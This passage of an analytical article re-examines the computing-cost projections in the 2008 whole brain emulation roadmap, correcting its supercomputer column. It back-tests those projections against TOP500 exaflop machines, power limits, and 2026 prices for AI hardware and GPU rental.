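The projected date depends more on whether Roadrunner's price was typical. The appendix mentions a small cluster called Microwulf that cost $48 per billion FLOPS in 2007, about half Roadrunner's price for the same speed. A Sun mainframe cost at least $496 per billion FLOPS. At the same growth rate, starting from Microwulf's price gives a date of 2024, and starting from the mainframe's gives 2029 or later. The paper gives the uncertainty in price as "at least one order of magnitude at any point in time", and a tenfold difference in either direction moves the date by 3.7 years.

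**The 500th machine.** An emulation project might not get the best computer in the world, but it could reasonably hope for one that just makes the list. The printed formula is

FLOPS = 8.996 × 10^6 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.92)

The left-hand side of the supercomputer formula should be in MFLOPS, not FLOPS. Taken literally, the formula gives the 500th fastest supercomputer of 2008 a speed of nine million FLOPS, which a few dollars' worth of hardware could match according to the roadmap's price formula for ordinary computers. TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) gives the entry level in June 2008 as 9.0 teraflops, or 9.0 million MFLOPS. With the corrected unit, the projected date is 2027.8 instead of 2051.

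This is close to the date for a $1 million budget because, at Roadrunner's price per FLOPS, $1 million bought almost exactly the speed of the 500th machine. But Sandberg and Bostrom thought a computer of this class would cost about $10 million. If so, it offered less than 1 MFLOPS per dollar, under a tenth of what Roadrunner offered. According to the appendix, Roadrunner seemed to break with earlier trends, which is a reason for caution about using its price for supercomputers in general.

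**Ordinary computers.** The formula for commodity machines, the kind anyone can buy off the shelf, is

MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (t − 2007)/5.6)

In 2007, a million dollars bought 2.33 × 10^12 FLOPS. Getting 10^18 FLOPS for the same money requires 5.63 tenfold increases. At 6.4 years per tenfold increase, the projected date is 2042.8, which the roadmap gives as 2042.

The conversion from MIPS is the weak point in this calculation, because the ratio of FLOPS to MIPS varied widely between machines. Earlier in the same appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom propose a more cautious formula, with an exponent of 0.8 that applies to the computer's total MIPS as well as to growth over time. An expensive machine then gets fewer FLOPS per dollar than a cheap one, and the date for 10^18 FLOPS becomes 2055. Their direct fit to Linpack performance per dollar needs no conversion. It has a decade time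 of 7.7 years, which gives a date of 2050 from the same starting value.

### The $1 million heading

The roadmap's main table has one column of dates for commodity computers and another for supercomputers. Both columns have the heading "Earliest year, $1 million", but the arithmetic shows that 2019 and 2042 assume different budgets as well as different trends.

The commodity column is fine. Its formula, with a budget of $1 million, reproduces every date in the column, provided one drops the fraction of a year as the authors evidently did. The supercomputer column is a different matter:

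| Required compute, FLOPS | Printed date, "$1 million" | Growth of the fastest machine | Roadmap's price formula, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2019 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 10^22 | 2033 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 10^25 | 2044 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 10^30 | 2063 | 2063 | 2070 |

The printed dates match those calculated from the growth of the fastest machine in every row, including the rows left out here. None match the price formula with $1 million, but they match it with $100 million, the price of Roadrunner, because the two calculations then have the same starting point and growth rate.

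The mistake is easy to see in the row for 10^15 FLOPS, which gives 2008 as the earliest year in which $1 million buys that much computing. The footnote for that date refers to Roadrunner, which cost a hundred times as much.

It isn't clear whether Sandberg and Bostrom meant to give dates for the fastest machine and mislabelled the column, or meant to use their price formula and lost a factor of 100. Either way, 2019 is a reasonable reading of the 2008 trend for the world's fastest computer. For a budget of $1 million, the same appendix implies 2026 or 2027.

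The roadmap also gives 2019 in a separate estimate, which may have helped to hide the problem. A table estimates when $1 million will buy enough memory for each kind of brain model, and the date for a spiking network is 2019. That date comes from a different trend, in which memory per dollar grows tenfold every 4.8 years. Enough processing at the same price would arrive about seven years after the memory, but the matching dates make both appear to arrive in 2019, so the date looks doubly supported.

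Later writers accepted the heading as accurate. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, reported that on current trends 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPS would cost $1 million "around 2019 to 2044". The price formula gives 2026 to 2052 for that range, and the commodity column gives 2042 to 2087. Sotala left out the commodity dates, so readers saw only the optimistic column, with a price a hundred times too low. Online summaries of the roadmap still reprint the column under its original heading.

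What the date means depends on the price. Sandberg later described $1 million as roughly the cost at which a simulated human becomes economically competitive with a real one. A single emulation that cost $100 million would be a scientific landmark but not a cheap source of labour.

### What a larger budget does

If ten times as much money buys ten times as many FLOPS, a larger budget brings the date forward by

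years gained = decade time × log₁₀(new budget / old budget)

For a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion, Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates and 19.1 from the commodity dates. Each figure is three decade times (the time a trend takes to improve tenfold), since $1 billion is three factors of ten above $1 million. Extra spending saves more years when the trend is slower, because each tenfold increase replaces a longer wait.

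For ordinary computers, this moves the date from 2042 to 2023. For supercomputers, it moves the date from 2019 to 2008, which can't be right, because the fastest computer in 2008, when the roadmap appeared, was a thousand times slower than the exaflop machine that $1 billion would supposedly have bought. At Roadrunner's price, $1 billion bought about 10^16 FLOPS, and an exaflop would have cost around $97 billion. The correct date for a $1 billion exaflop supercomputer is 2015. Subtracting 11.1 years from 2026 gives this date, as does subtracting 3.7 years from 2019, since $1 billion is ten times the price of Roadrunner.

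Reducing the required compute has the same effect as raising the budget. The roadmap counts a mouse brain as having 0.1% of the synapses of a human brain, so it puts mouse emulations 11 or 19 years earlier than human ones. An emulation that runs at a tenth of normal speed needs a tenth of the FLOPS, which makes it possible 3.7 or 6.4 years earlier.

Sandberg accounted for money more carefully in 2014. His model multiplies computing per dollar by an explicit budget, drawn at random between $1 million and $1 billion so that each tenfold range is equally likely. This avoids confusing the fastest machine's performance with the computing a project can afford.

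### Why the choice of data moves the date by decades

The roadmap's two printed dates are 23 years apart, or almost 24 before rounding. The gap has three sources, which can be separated by changing one input at a time.

Correcting the budget from $100 million to $1 million delays the projected date by 7.4 years, from 2019.1 to 2026.5. Replacing Roadrunner's value for money with that of ordinary computers, while keeping the supercomputer growth rate, adds only 1.4 years. Then changing the time for tenfold growth from 3.7 years to 6.4 adds another 15 years.

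So most of the gap comes from the growth rate. An error in the decade time is multiplied by the number of tenfold increases needed, which is 5.6 for ordinary computers, so an extra year per tenfold increase delays the date by about 5.6 years. Getting the starting value wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by only one or two years.

There is good reason to doubt that the faster rate applies to a fixed budget, since much of it probably came from adding processors to each machine. TOP500 reported that the average system on its June 2008 list had 4,850 cores, up from 3,290 six months earlier. Part of that increase came from replacing two-core chips with four-core chips, which can improve FLOPS per dollar, but adding more chips generally raises the cost. If FLOPS per dollar grew only as fast in supercomputers as in ordinary computers, $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOPS in about 2040 instead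 of 2026, even starting from Roadrunner's favourable price.

Growth was also unusually fast in the starting year. The combined speed of all 500 machines grew by a factor of 2.4 in the year to June 2008, compared with 1.9 in a typical year on the 3.7-year trend. TOP500 attributes this to the new four-core chips, which HPL could use very well.

Even within one series, the projected date depends on which years the forecaster includes. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* summarises Nordhaus's results by period. Performance per dollar grew by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by around 80% a year from 1980 to 2001, with an average of 55% a year since 1940. A tenfold increase takes nearly nine years or more at the 1960s and 1970s rate, about four years at the 1980–2001 rate, and a little over five years at the average rate.

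Sandberg and Bostrom found similar swings in McCallum's table. When they fitted the curve to 20-year stretches, the decade times clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years. They guessed that the slow stretch, in the 1970s and 1980s, came from an influx of cheap home computers with weak processors. If so, it reflects what people were buying more than the limits of the technology. With decade times of 3.5 and 8.7 years, the commodity formula gives 2029 and 2062.

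The choice of curve can affect the projected date as much as the choice of data. In Sandberg's model, which also requires brain scanning and neuroscience to be ready, the median date for an emulation is 2064 if computing per dollar follows a curve that eventually levels off. The median is 2059 with Nordhaus's data and 2115 with a plain exponential. The exponential gives a later date, despite its unlimited growth, because it follows the long-run average and misses the faster progress after 2000, which the levelling curve can follow before it flattens.

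### What the authors thought could go wrong

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated their dates by assuming that Moore's law "continues unchanged". They expected all such trends to break eventually, and thought supercomputers might soon run into limits on energy, cooling and floor space. The semiconductor industry's own roadmap made fairly confident projections only up to 2016 and listed unsolved research problems up to 2022.

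The roadmap also cites a 2004 study by Erik DeBenedictis, who expected heat to become the main obstacle for massively parallel computers and estimated that the technology of the time would reach its limit between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. The performance projected for 2019 falls within that range. But the supercomputer trend passes 10^21 in 2030, so the roadmap's later dates, such as 2033 for an electrophysiological model, depend on a new kind of hardware. The appendix lists candidates, from optical computing to molecular electronics, but describes what would replace semiconductors as conjectural.

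Like Kurzweil, they were still fairly optimistic that growth would survive a change of technology, partly because large companies had money at stake. They thought growth was more likely to slow gradually for economic reasons, for instance if demand fell or chip factories became too expensive. Consumer computing might also become less useful for emulation by trading speed for lower power use.

Some of their caveats suggest earlier dates. They treated commodity computers as a lower bound because those machines were not yet very parallel, and they thought custom-built hardware could improve value for money by one or two orders of magnitude. They also mention in a footnote a debate over whether consumer graphics chips already delivered a billion FLOPS for about $0.20, but they don't state the precision. At that price, a $1 million budget would have reached 10^18 FLOPS in 2016 or 2017 on the supercomputer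 trend and around 2022 on the commodity trend, if a brain model could run on such chips.

Their overall conclusion, much less precise than the table's dates, was that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if an electrophysiological model is detailed enough. This still holds after the correction to the supercomputer column, which moves the date for $1 million from 2033 to 2041. On the commodity trend, $1 million doesn't buy enough computing power until 2068, and a project would need the full $1 billion to buy it by 2049.

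## Did exaflop machines arrive when they were projected to?

An exaflop machine first appeared on the TOP500 list in May 2022, about three years after the 2019 date that Sandberg and Bostrom had calculated. That is a small error for an eleven-year forecast, but the growth rate behind it has since proved far too high. If the fastest machine had kept getting ten times faster every 3.7 years, it would now run the HPL benchmark at nearly 100 exaflops, whereas the current leader runs it at 2.2.

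### What the industry expected

The people who compile the TOP500 had been making such forecasts for years, with some success. In 1997, when only one computer on the list exceeded a teraflop (10^12 FLOPS), the list's co-founder Hans Meuer predicted that all 500 would do so by 2005, and they did. HPCwire's *A Decade and a Half of the TOP500* (2008) gives Meuer's next projections: the first petaflop machine in November 2008, a list consisting only of petaflop machines in June 2016, and the first exaflop machine by November 2018. The first petaflop machine, Roadrunner, arrived five months earlier than he projected.

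In *Supercomputers*, Meuer and Gietl (2012) later fitted a curve to all 39 lists published up to then. The top machine's speed was doubling every 13.2 months, or growing tenfold every 3.65 years, and the curve reached an exaflop by 2019. They also noticed that speeds had grown a thousandfold every eleven years. The Cray-2 passed a gigaflop (10^9 FLOPS) in 1986, Intel's ASCI Red a teraflop in 1997, and Roadrunner a petaflop in 2008. Adding another eleven years also gives 2019.

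Engineers were meanwhile aiming to build exaflop machines by 2018. The US Department of Energy held a workshop in December 2009 on how to do this, and its report, *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, treats the date as a goal. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* ("exascale" means computing at 10^18 FLOPS) lists delivery in 2018 as a design constraint, along with a price under $200 million and power consumption under 20 megawatts (MW). This target agreed with the TOP500 trend, but that adds little evidence for either, since the planners knew the trend well.

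The target then slipped to 2020. Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia gave that year as the supercomputing community's goal and named power as the main obstacle. They thought energy efficiency had to improve more than twentyfold.

### Warnings about power, and a bet

In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked a panel of experts whether anyone could build an exaflop machine by 2015 that would use no more than 20 MW and fit in 500 racks. Peter Kogge, the computer architect who led the study, explained in *The Tops in Flops* (2011) that moving data was a bigger problem than the arithmetic itself. One arithmetic operation then took about 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and engineers could expect to get this down to between 5 and 10. But a typical operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so the machine also has to move almost 200 bits to and from memory.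 With a conventional design, the panel expected the total in 2015 to be at least 1,000 picojoules per operation, while the 20 MW limit allowed only 20. At 10^18 operations per second, 1,000 picojoules per operation comes to a gigawatt, the output of a large power station.

The panel then designed a machine from scratch, with low-voltage chips and memory attached directly to each processor. It still needed 67 MW, and Kogge thought that was optimistic because it assumed that most of the data a program needed would be close by. A later study suggested something like 500 MW. The machine would also have had more than 160 million processor cores, and programmers were already struggling to get more than 5 to 10 percent of a supercomputer's peak speed.

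DARPA published the study in September 2008, the same year that Sandberg and Bostrom's brain emulation roadmap extended the supercomputer trend to 2019. According to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*, the study called current technology trends "insufficient" for an exaflop machine within five to ten years. A group of engineers had worked out how much energy such a machine would need and concluded that the supercomputer trend would probably not hold.

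In 2010, Horst Simon, one of the TOP500's editors, bet Thomas Lippert, the head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, $1,000 that there would be no exaflop machine by 2019. Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future* describes how they doubled the stakes at a conference in June 2011, where Simon said, "Everyone is talking about exascale but nobody is doing anything about it."

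Simon explained the reasoning in an interview, *Horst Simon* (Bashor, 2014). For twenty years, growth had come from Moore's law and from using more processors in parallel, and anyone who extrapolated the trend had a good chance of being right. Simon thought the next ten years would be different. Clock speeds had stopped rising in 2004 because of power limits, and the recent gains in efficiency came from a one-time switch to simpler processors and to accelerators, which are chips derived from graphics hardware. Even measuring the speed would be difficult, since an HPL run that took 25 to 30 hours on a petaflop machine would take five or six days on an exaflop one.

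Simon also gave the bet a precise test, which was whether a machine with an HPL score above an exaflop would be No. 1 on the TOP500 by November 2019. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led that list. TOP500's *November 2019* (2019) gives its speed as 148.6 petaflops, less than a sixth of what Lippert needed.

### When the machines came

Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, passed the threshold two and a half years later. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) gives Frontier's first HPL score as 1.102 exaflops. Four more machines have followed, including one now at Lippert's centre.

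| Machine | Country | First listed at an exaflop | Current HPL speed, exaflops | Power, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | United States | May 2022 | 1.353 | 24.6 |
| Aurora | United States | May 2024 | 1.012 | 38.7 |
| El Capitan | United States | November 2024 | 1.809 | 29.7 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | November 2025 | 1.000 | 15.8 |
| LineShine | China | June 2026 | 2.198 | 42.2 |

Frontier delivered 52.23 billion FLOPS per watt, or 19 picojoules per operation, and drew 21 MW in total. That met DARPA's allowance of 20 picojoules, seven years after DARPA's date. The engineers were right that 2015 was impossible and that the trend would fail. But Kogge was too pessimistic when he wrote in 2011 that a practical exaflop machine might not be possible in the foreseeable future. Simon was also wrong about efficiency. Frontier was 25 times as efficient as Sequoia, the leader in June 2012,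 which delivered about 2 billion FLOPS per watt.

Frontier probably wasn't the first exaflop machine. In autumn 2021, The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that two Chinese supercomputers had passed an exaflop on HPL that March. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier* gives their speed as around 1.05 exaflops, with a theoretical peak of 1.3. The scores come from unnamed sources, and nobody submitted them to the TOP500. The machines themselves are better documented, because their developers described scientific calculations run on them in papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, a major supercomputing award.

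It is less clear why they stayed off the list. The United States imposed trade restrictions on Chinese supercomputing centres and their suppliers in April 2021, a month after the tests. Some of The Next Platform's sources suspected another motive, that Frontier might soon have pushed the Chinese machines out of first place. If the reported scores are right, the first exaflop machine was about two years late instead of three.

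### How the date depends on the benchmark

The arrival date also depends on the definition of an exaflop. When Frontier appeared, TOP500 said that Japan's Fugaku could arguably be called an exaflop machine too, because its theoretical peak exceeded one exaflop. That peak must be at a lower precision, because TOP500 lists Fugaku's 64-bit peak as 537 petaflops. Summit met the same standard even earlier. It had 26,136 Nvidia V100 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 125 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, for a total of about 3.3 exaflops.

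| What counts as an exaflop | First to reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak at 16 bits | Summit, about 3.3 exaflops | 2018 |
| HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark | Fugaku, about 2 exaflops | June 2021 or earlier |
| HPL at 64 bits, reported but never listed | Two Chinese machines, about 1.05 exaflops | March 2021 |
| HPL at 64 bits, listed | Frontier, 1.102 exaflops | May 2022 |
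| HPCG, the memory-bound benchmark | None yet; LineShine leads with 0.022 exaflops | Not reached |

The fair comparison is with the 64-bit HPL dates, because Meuer projected HPL scores and Sandberg and Bostrom used the same data. Summit could be said to have met the 2018 target, but only by a different measure.

Supercomputers are still far from an exaflop on HPCG. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1 as the TOP500 Enters a New Global Exascale Era* (2026) reports 22.00 petaflops for LineShine, 17.41 for El Capitan and 16.00 for Fugaku. Fugaku has only a fifth of LineShine's HPL speed but almost three quarters of its HPCG speed. Similarly, Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world in 2011, had fallen to 20th on HPL by June 2019 but was still third on HPCG.

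In June 2019 the HPCG record was Summit's 2.93 petaflops, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2019). Growth from there to LineShine's 22 petaflops amounts to a tenfold increase every eight years, which would put the first exaflop on HPCG in about 2039. Much of that growth came from Fugaku, though. The record rose only 38 percent from Fugaku's score on the May 2022 list to LineShine's, and at that pace the first exaflop would come in the 2070s. Neither date is a reliable forecast, because the HPCG record has changed hands only a few times since 2019.

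### Testing the trend

A back-test compares an old forecasting rule's predictions with what happened. Here the rule is the roadmap's assumption that performance grows tenfold every 3.7 years, starting from Roadrunner's 1.026 petaflops in June 2008.

| List | Fastest machine | Measured HPL speed | Projected speed | Measured compared with projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | Sequoia | 16.3 petaflops | 12.4 petaflops | 1.3 times as fast |
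| November 2019 | Summit | 0.149 exaflops | 1.25 exaflops | 8 times too slow |
| May 2022 | Frontier | 1.10 exaflops | 6.2 exaflops | 6 times too slow |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.20 exaflops | 75 exaflops | 34 times too slow |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.20 exaflops | 98 exaflops | 44 times too slow |

Anyone who checked the forecast in 2012 would have found the record slightly ahead of schedule.

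From Roadrunner to LineShine, speed grew by a factor of 2,142 in eighteen years, so the decade time actually achieved was

18.0 / log₁₀(2,142) = 18.0 / 3.33 = 5.4 years

Growth slowed considerably over the period this average covers. The decade time was 3.3 years between June 2008 and June 2012, 5.5 years over the next ten years, and 13.3 years from Frontier to LineShine. The last figure compares just two machines, so a single new computer could change it a lot. The record moves in jumps because a machine that reaches the top usually stays there for several lists.

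The speed of the 500th-ranked machine is a smoother measure because no single purchase determines it. It was 9.0 teraflops in June 2008, and the roadmap's formula projected tenfold growth every 3.92 years, which would give 450 petaflops by November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports an actual speed of 2.857 petaflops, about 160 times lower. Only eight machines on the list are faster than 450 petaflops.

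Since 2008, the performance of the 500th machine has grown tenfold every 7.4 years on average, and here too most of the slowdown is recent. TOP500 (2019) reported an entry level of 1.022 petaflops in June 2019, the first time every machine on the list had reached a petaflop. This was three years later than Meuer had projected. The entry level has less than tripled in the seven years since then, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take nearly 17 years.

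Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines has held up better. The total rose from 123 petaflops in June 2012 to 1.65 exaflops in November 2019 and 19.57 exaflops in November 2026. A tenfold increase took about 6.5 years in both periods. Growth therefore slowed once, early on, and then kept a steady average pace, while a few very large machines made up an increasing share of the total. The five exaflop machines now account for 38 percent of it.

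### How much do the missing machines matter?

Part of the slowdown may be an illusion caused by the list becoming less complete. China had 173 machines on it in May 2022 and has only 18 now, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). If 155 Chinese machines returned and all qualified, today's 345th machine would become the 500th. Interpolating between the published speeds of the 100th and 500th machines puts it at perhaps 4 or 5 petaflops, which is higher than 2.857 but far below 450.

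The AI data centres matter more for the top of the list. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, has 14,400 H100 chips and scores 561 petaflops, or 39 teraflops per chip. If xAI's Colossus matched that speed per chip with its original 100,000 H100s, it would score about 3.9 exaflops and take first place. Larger clusters exist, but scaling up this figure may not give their scores, because newer AI chips often sacrifice 64-bit speed for faster low-precision arithmetic. Even at 3.9 exaflops, the fastest machine would be 25 times slower than the trend.

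Performance is also below the trend when measured in mixed precision. El Capitan holds the HPL-MxP record at 16.7 exaflops, about a sixth of the 98 exaflops projected for 64-bit HPL.

### Why growth slowed

For about thirty years, engineers could make transistors smaller without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses when switching is roughly

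power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of k and lower its voltage by the same factor. Its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) also falls by a factor of k, and it can switch k times as often. Power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency, so each transistor uses 1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, the chip uses the same power as before. This is called Dennard scaling.

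It broke down in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without letting too much current leak through switched-off transistors. If the voltage stays the same, shrinking a transistor doesn't reduce its power use, because the lower capacitance and the higher frequency cancel out. A chip with twice as many transistors, each running faster, then produces twice as much heat. Chip makers responded by holding clock speeds at around 3 gigahertz and adding processor cores. LineShine's processors run at only 1.55 gigahertz, but the machine has 13.8 million cores.

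Dennard scaling had therefore ended before Sandberg and Bostrom fitted their curve, but the record speeds didn't show it yet because supercomputer builders could still add processors, use more electricity and switch to accelerators. Roadrunner was an early machine with accelerators, combining ordinary processors with a version of the Cell chip from the PlayStation 3. Someone forecasting from the speeds alone could not have known that one of the main causes of their growth had ended.

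Power figures help explain the later slowdown, because a machine's speed is its efficiency multiplied by its power. From Sequoia to Frontier, speed grew 68-fold because efficiency rose 25-fold and power rose from about 8 MW to 21 MW. From Frontier's debut to LineShine, speed and power both doubled, while efficiency didn't change.

LineShine uses a Chinese processor and no accelerators, which makes it less efficient than the best machines, but those haven't improved much either. The leader of the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by efficiency, delivered 62.8 billion FLOPS per watt in May 2022. The current leader delivers 73.28 billion, an improvement of 17 percent in more than four years. A machine with the 98 exaflops projected by the old trend would draw 1.9 gigawatts at LineShine's efficiency.

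Money was also a limit. According to HPCwire's *Experts Discuss the Future of Supercomputers* (2013), Jack Dongarra, who created the Linpack benchmark, estimated that the hardware alone for an exaflop machine in about 2020 would cost $200 million. This was about twice the price of Roadrunner. Simon complained in 2011 that the US budget had too little room for the new technologies, and in 2014 that Congress still wasn't providing enough. Extrapolating the trend meant assuming that governments would keep paying for whatever the next machine required.

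Owners also keep their machines for longer. In 2012, Meuer and Gietl expected a computer to fall from first place to 500th in six to eight years. China's Tianhe-1A led the list in November 2010 with 2.57 petaflops. Sixteen years later, the slowest machine on the list is only 11 percent faster. Fugaku took first place in 2020 and is still ninth.

The list once turned over much faster. The slowest machine on the June 2012 list would have ranked 330th seven months earlier, so faster computers had filled about 170 places in a single edition. The November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, a record low, and at that rate replacing all 500 would take more than nine years. None of its top ten had changed position or improved its score. The fastest newcomer, South Korea's Hanggang, entered in 12th place with 343 petaflops.

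ITPro reports that TOP500's editors see this as a sign that growth has moved to AI data centres, not that technology has stalled. In their view, the owners of these data centres are buying up chips and memory that supercomputing centres would otherwise use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold per year, or tenfold every 2.5 years. By comparison, the combined speed of the TOP500 rose by 4.4 percent in the last six months.

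This can explain the record low in new machines in 2026 and probably some of the weak growth in the years just before. But Summit was already eight times below the trend in November 2019, long before the current shortage of AI hardware. Limits on power and budgets explain that earlier shortfall much better.

### Why the error at 10^18 looked small

The first exaflop machine arrived just under three years late, because the three tenfold increases from Roadrunner to an exaflop each took 0.9 years longer than projected, on average. The delay was limited because errors had only three tenfold increases over which to build up, and growth had been on schedule for the first four years. The timing of Frontier also reduced the average. From Roadrunner to Summit in November 2019, a tenfold increase took an average of 5.3 years. Frontier was more than seven times as fast as Summit, and its arrival brought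 the average down to 4.6 years.

The delay was already growing when LineShine took first place. The old trend projected a machine of its speed for late 2020, so it arrived almost six years late. A threshold also hides how far actual speeds have fallen behind the projection. When Frontier passed one exaflop, the trend had reached six exaflops, but a forecaster who asked only whether exaflop machines existed would have counted the prediction as roughly correct.

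The difference matters most for brain models that need more than 10^18 FLOPS. The roadmap projected that the fastest computer would reach 10^22 FLOPS, the speed it gives as necessary for an electrophysiological model, in 2033. The fastest machine on the TOP500 would reach that speed in about 2046 if growth continued from LineShine's speed at the average pace since 2008, or in about 2075 at the pace since Frontier.

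## When does 10^18 FLOPS become affordable?

Exaflop machines have existed since 2022, but only governments have put them on the TOP500 list. The American ones with published prices cost around $600 million each. The roadmap's dates assumed a budget of $1 million, while Moravec and Kurzweil assumed a $1,000 computer. In late 2026, 10^18 FLOPS costs about $330 million at 64 bits and about $3 million at 4 bits, so it still exceeds both budgets.

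### What an exaflop costs now

El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer, cost $600 million to build, according to Space.com's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. It runs HPL at 1.809 exaflops, so at 64-bit precision the price is

$600 million / 1.809 = $332 million per exaflop

That price leaves out the building. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan* gives a budget of $100 million for modernising the site. If the laboratory had spent all of it, the price would be $387 million per exaflop.

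The usual chip for comparison at 16 bits is Nvidia's H100, which has a theoretical speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOPS. An exaflop takes about 1,010 of them, which cost $26 million at the 2025 price of $26,000 each that Epoch AI uses. A working machine also needs ordinary processors and a network. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that the hardware of xAI's Colossus had cost $7 billion by March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips and a speed of 1.98 × 10^20 FLOPS. That is $35 million per exaflop.

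Nvidia's current product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a server rack with 72 GPUs (graphics processors, now the standard AI chips). The company lists its speed as 0.288 exaflops at 16 bits, 1.26 at 8 bits and 2.52 at 4 bits. Morgan Stanley estimates that big cloud companies pay about $7.8 million per rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. At that price, an exaflop costs about $27 million at 16 bits, $6.2 million at 8 bits and $3.1 million at 4 bits.

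| Hardware and precision | Price per exaflop | Multiple of $1 million | Multiple of $1,000 | Power per exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, 64-bit, measured with HPL | $332 million | 332 | 332,000 | 16.4 MW |
| Colossus in 2025, 16-bit, theoretical | $35 million | 35 | 35,000 | 1.5 MW |
| Vera Rubin rack, 16-bit, theoretical | $27 million | 27 | 27,000 | 0.63 MW |
| Vera Rubin rack, 8-bit, theoretical | $6.2 million | 6.2 | 6,200 | 0.14 MW |
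| Vera Rubin rack, 4-bit, theoretical | $3.1 million | 3.1 | 3,100 | 0.07 MW |

A single rack therefore reaches an exaflop at 8 bits. At 64 bits it reaches only 0.0024 exaflops, so an exaflop would take 417 racks and cost $3.25 billion, ten times as much as the same speed costs on El Capitan.

The table somewhat understates the AI hardware's price per exaflop because it uses theoretical speeds for that hardware. Using El Capitan's theoretical speed, which is 2.79 exaflops according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025), would lower its price to $215 million per exaflop. Pilz and colleagues assume that AI training runs achieve 40% of the theoretical speed on average, which raises the price of a sustained 16-bit exaflop on Vera Rubin racks to $68 million.

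The 64-bit price is a good test of the roadmap's two price formulas. For the end of 2026, the supercomputer formula gives less than $1 million per exaflop, and the ordinary-computer formula gives about $320 million in 2007 dollars, or roughly $500 million today. The ordinary-computer formula was much closer, and even a little pessimistic. From Roadrunner in 2008 to El Capitan in 2024, 64-bit speed per dollar in leading supercomputers grew tenfold every 6.7 years, whereas the roadmap had assumed 3.7 years for supercomputers and 6.4 for ordinary computers. The ordinary-computer formula also implied that a $1 billion project could reach an exaflop in 2023, and Frontier did so in 2022 for about $600 million.

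Moravec's forecast looks better than the multiples of $1,000 in the table suggest, because he thought a brain needed only 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap computers to reach that in the 2020s. A $1,000 share of a Vera Rubin rack performs 1.6 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, which is enough if each operation counts as an instruction. Nobody sells a share that small (1/7,800 of a rack), but cloud companies rent out single chips by the hour.

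### Rent and electricity

In mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, a 16-bit exaflop costs

1,010 × $2.74 = about $2,800 per hour

That comes to $66,000 a day, or $24 million a year, which is nearly the purchase price of the chips. Without a long contract, it can cost much more. The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At that rate, an exaflop costs about $4,500 an hour.

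Rents don't always fall as chips improve. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that show H100 rents dropping from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. Demand then exceeded supply, and rents rose. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports on a data set, cited by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that shows increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. Rents for the six-year-old A100 also rose. By this measure, computing became less affordable in 2026 even though better chips were on sale.

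Electricity is a small part of the cost at today's hardware prices. The $27 million price of a 16-bit exaflop, spread over five years of continuous use, is about $620 an hour. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, Nvidia's figures for a 100 MW data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs imply an electricity cost of $50 an hour for an exaflop at 16 bits and less than $6 at 4 bits. Electricity for an exaflop on El Capitan costs about $1,300 an hour at the same rate.

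Electricity would be a much larger part of the cost if hardware became as cheap as the forecasters hoped. At today's energy efficiency, a 16-bit exaflop machine bought for $1 million would use $440,000 of electricity a year, so its power bills would exceed its price in less than two and a half years. Even at 4 bits, a $1,000 exaflop machine would draw 71 kilowatts, as much as nearly 60 American homes, and would use $1,000 of electricity in about a week. Price-performance charts usually leave out these bills. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, includes only purchase prices, not electricity, cooling or infrastructure.

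### How fast the price is falling

Most measurements of price-performance over the past two decades give a decade time of between six and eight years.

The oldest relevant series is from AI Impacts, which found in 2019 that the FLOPS a dollar buys in ordinary processors had historically grown tenfold every 7.7 years. Epoch AI lists this result in a comparison of earlier work, along with Bergal's much slower result for GPUs, tenfold every 14.7 years.

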